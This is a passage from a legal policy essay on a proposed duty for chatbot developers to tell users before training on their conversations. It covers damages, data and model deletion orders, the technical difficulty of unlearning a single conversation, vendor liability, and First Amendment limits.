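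A fixed sum set by statute avoids the guesswork, but the total can be just as excessive. California allows $5,000 per violation for secret recordings, and at that rate the same 100 million users would be owed $500 billion. A legislature that wanted a workable claim would have to choose a much smaller sum, cap the total or let judges adjust it. It could also reserve larger awards for developers that broke an explicit promise or ignored a user's refusal.

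### Deleting the data, or the model

An order to delete the stored transcript is the easiest remedy to justify, and it protects the user from later leaks and new uses. It works only if the developer can still find the conversation. Separating a copy from the user's account makes it harder to trace to her, but it also prevents her from having that copy deleted.

The FTC has gone further and ordered companies to delete models. According to the agency, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched it on, but for most users it was already on and could not be turned off. The company also used faces extracted from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those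 photos and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

The facts are close to a broken promise about training, and the remedy reaches the gain that makes the breach worthwhile. It suits a small model built largely from the misused data. A leading chatbot learns from a vast body of text, in which consumer chats are one part, and hundreds of millions of people rely on it. A court would be unlikely to order a developer to destroy the whole model over an inadequate notice. It would have more proportionate options, such as:

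- ordering the developer to leave the conversations out of its next model
- requiring it to withdraw a version fine-tuned mainly on those conversations and return to an earlier one
- barring it from training on consumer chats until an independent auditor has approved its notice.

### Why one conversation is hard to remove

*Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that Europeans can have their data deleted from a company's servers but not from its models. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once a company has trained on the data.

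Each training step adjusts the weights using one batch of text:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient measures, for each weight, how much a small increase would worsen the model's predictions on that batch, so subtracting it from the weights improves them. If the woman's conversation is in batch 5,000, it slightly changes the weights after that step. The developer could in principle record that change and subtract it later. But the program calculated the gradient for batch 5,001 from weights that her conversation had already changed, and so on through every later batch. Subtracting the recorded change would leave these later effects in place, and no part of the model holds only her text.

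The only sure way to remove a conversation's influence from a model is to retrain without it, starting from a copy saved before the model was trained on it. Retraining a large model can be extremely expensive, and new deletion requests would arrive before the work was finished. A developer can train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that it needs to retrain only the part that used the conversation, but this tends to produce a worse model.

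Methods that take less computation adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the text or shows signs of having been trained on it. They have drawbacks as a court-ordered remedy. The developer needs a copy of the conversation to remove its influence, so it would have to keep what the user wants deleted. The result is hard to verify, because a model that has stopped repeating a passage may still contain traces of it, and further training can make the passage reappear. The adjustment can also damage what the model learned from other people's text.

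The Texas note goes too far when it explains the problem by stating that models do not contain copies of their training data. Sometimes they effectively do, since researchers have extracted most of a *Harry Potter* novel from a commercial model. An ordinary chat that appears once probably influences the model too little to hurt the user. That is a reason for courts to concentrate on memorised text, which a developer can test for and block, and to rely on monetary remedies or limits on future training for the rest. It is also a reason to require the notice before training, since no later remedy fully reverses the training.

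### Vendors and later users

A developer should answer for the contractors who read chats and the firms that store them, because they act on its instructions and the woman never chose them. But a vendor that kept transcripts to train its own model would be making its own secondary use, and a court could hold it directly liable if it knew that users had not agreed.

Holding more distant companies liable raises a problem that worried the majority in *Moore*, which refused to make innocent researchers liable for cells they had obtained in good faith. A clinic that licenses a finished model usually cannot know whose conversations were used to train it. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that the European regulators' opinion treats the effect of unlawful training on later uses of a model as depending on the circumstances,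 and works through three scenarios. A sensible rule for the disclosure duty would make a later company liable only if it knew of the breach or ignored clear signs of it, such as a regulator's finding. People who only chat with the model should never be liable.

Buyers of chat logs deserve less sympathy, because they can ask how the seller got them. The EU may soon loosen its rules for these buyers. Under the Council's position, as KIberblick describes it, data stripped of identifying details would not count as personal for a buyer that cannot identify the people in it. An unwitting user's chats could then lose the GDPR's protection when sold, at least until they reached somebody who could identify her.

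### Free speech

Any American version of the duty would have to comply with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Limiting how developers use conversations raises different First Amendment questions from requiring them to publish a notice.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the main obstacle to limits on how developers use conversations. Vermont had required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell the doctor's prescribing records for marketing or drug companies could use them for marketing. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that there was a strong argument that such records are speech and that Vermont had singled out marketers. A developer could argue that a rule against training on lawfully obtained chats also restricts its use of information.

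Balkin designed the information-fiduciary idea largely to answer this argument. He reasons that a state can forbid a lawyer to sell a client's secrets, and nobody considers that censorship. The lawyer learned the secrets in a relationship of trust, and the First Amendment mainly protects public debate, not the handling of confidences. If online companies have a similar relationship with their users, the state can restrict how they use what users tell them.

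Feld accepts Balkin's view of what the First Amendment is for but doubts that the fiduciary label adds anything. Legislatures already regulate private commercial speech through warranty rules, disclosure rules and professional ethics codes, and Feld finds no sign that courts are stricter with statutes than with judge-made duties. As evidence that a well-prepared privacy statute can survive a First Amendment challenge, he cites federal appeals court decisions from 2009 that upheld rules on telephone companies' customer records. Those decisions are weaker support than they appear because they predate *Sorrell*.

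In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less First Amendment protection, which weakens any argument that depends on calling someone a professional or a fiduciary. But the Court left informed-consent rules in place because they regulate what professionals do and affect their speech only incidentally. A disclosure duty would therefore be safest if it followed that model and required developers to inform users before using their data.

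Required notices are easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a business's own services if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA*, by contrast, California had required pregnancy clinics to advertise state-funded abortions, which other providers offered and many of the clinics opposed.

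The specimen notice falls mostly on the safe side because it states facts about the developer's own conduct, such as whether it trains on chats, sells the resulting models and lets staff read conversations. A statement like "we keep it for up to five years" should also be hard to challenge. A requirement to give an opinion would be riskier. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force online companies to write reports assessing whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A law requiring a chatbot company to warn users about the dangers of confiding in it would probably face a similar challenge.

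### Judges or legislators?

A judge could recognise the duty in the woman's case without waiting for anyone else to act, and could apply it to what the developer had already done. Later judges could refine it as chatbots changed. But developers would have to guess what to disclose until several cases had reached appeal, which may take years, and arbitration clauses would keep many cases out of court.

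Feld objects that a judge-made duty would also cover too few companies. Cars, thermostats and toys collect personal information, and data brokers trade it, without any relationship a court would call fiduciary. He prefers to use the fiduciary idea as a model for legislation. The objection is weaker for chatbots, since the company that answers a health question has a relationship with the person asking. It still applies to a developer that buys chats from somebody else.

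A statute can settle most of the points on which the woman's lawsuit would fail. It can state who owes the duty, set a modest sum for each breach, put the burden of proof on the company that holds the records, and let an agency sue. The Texas note proposes that states use their consumer protection laws to require opt-in consent before companies train on what users post online. It describes a federal privacy law as unlikely soon, noting that a bipartisan bill introduced in early 2024 had failed by that summer. The proposal concerns public posts such as videos and photographs, but it fits private conversations at least as well, because people who share a blood test with a chatbot don't mean to publish it.

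As of December 2026, neither the Data Care Act nor New York's privacy bill is close to passing, and both will soon lapse. The European proposal has the best prospects, and it would make it easier to train on conversations without asking users. If the European Parliament adopted the Council's text, a developer would still have to notify its users and give them a way to object. The woman would have to find the notice and object before training began.
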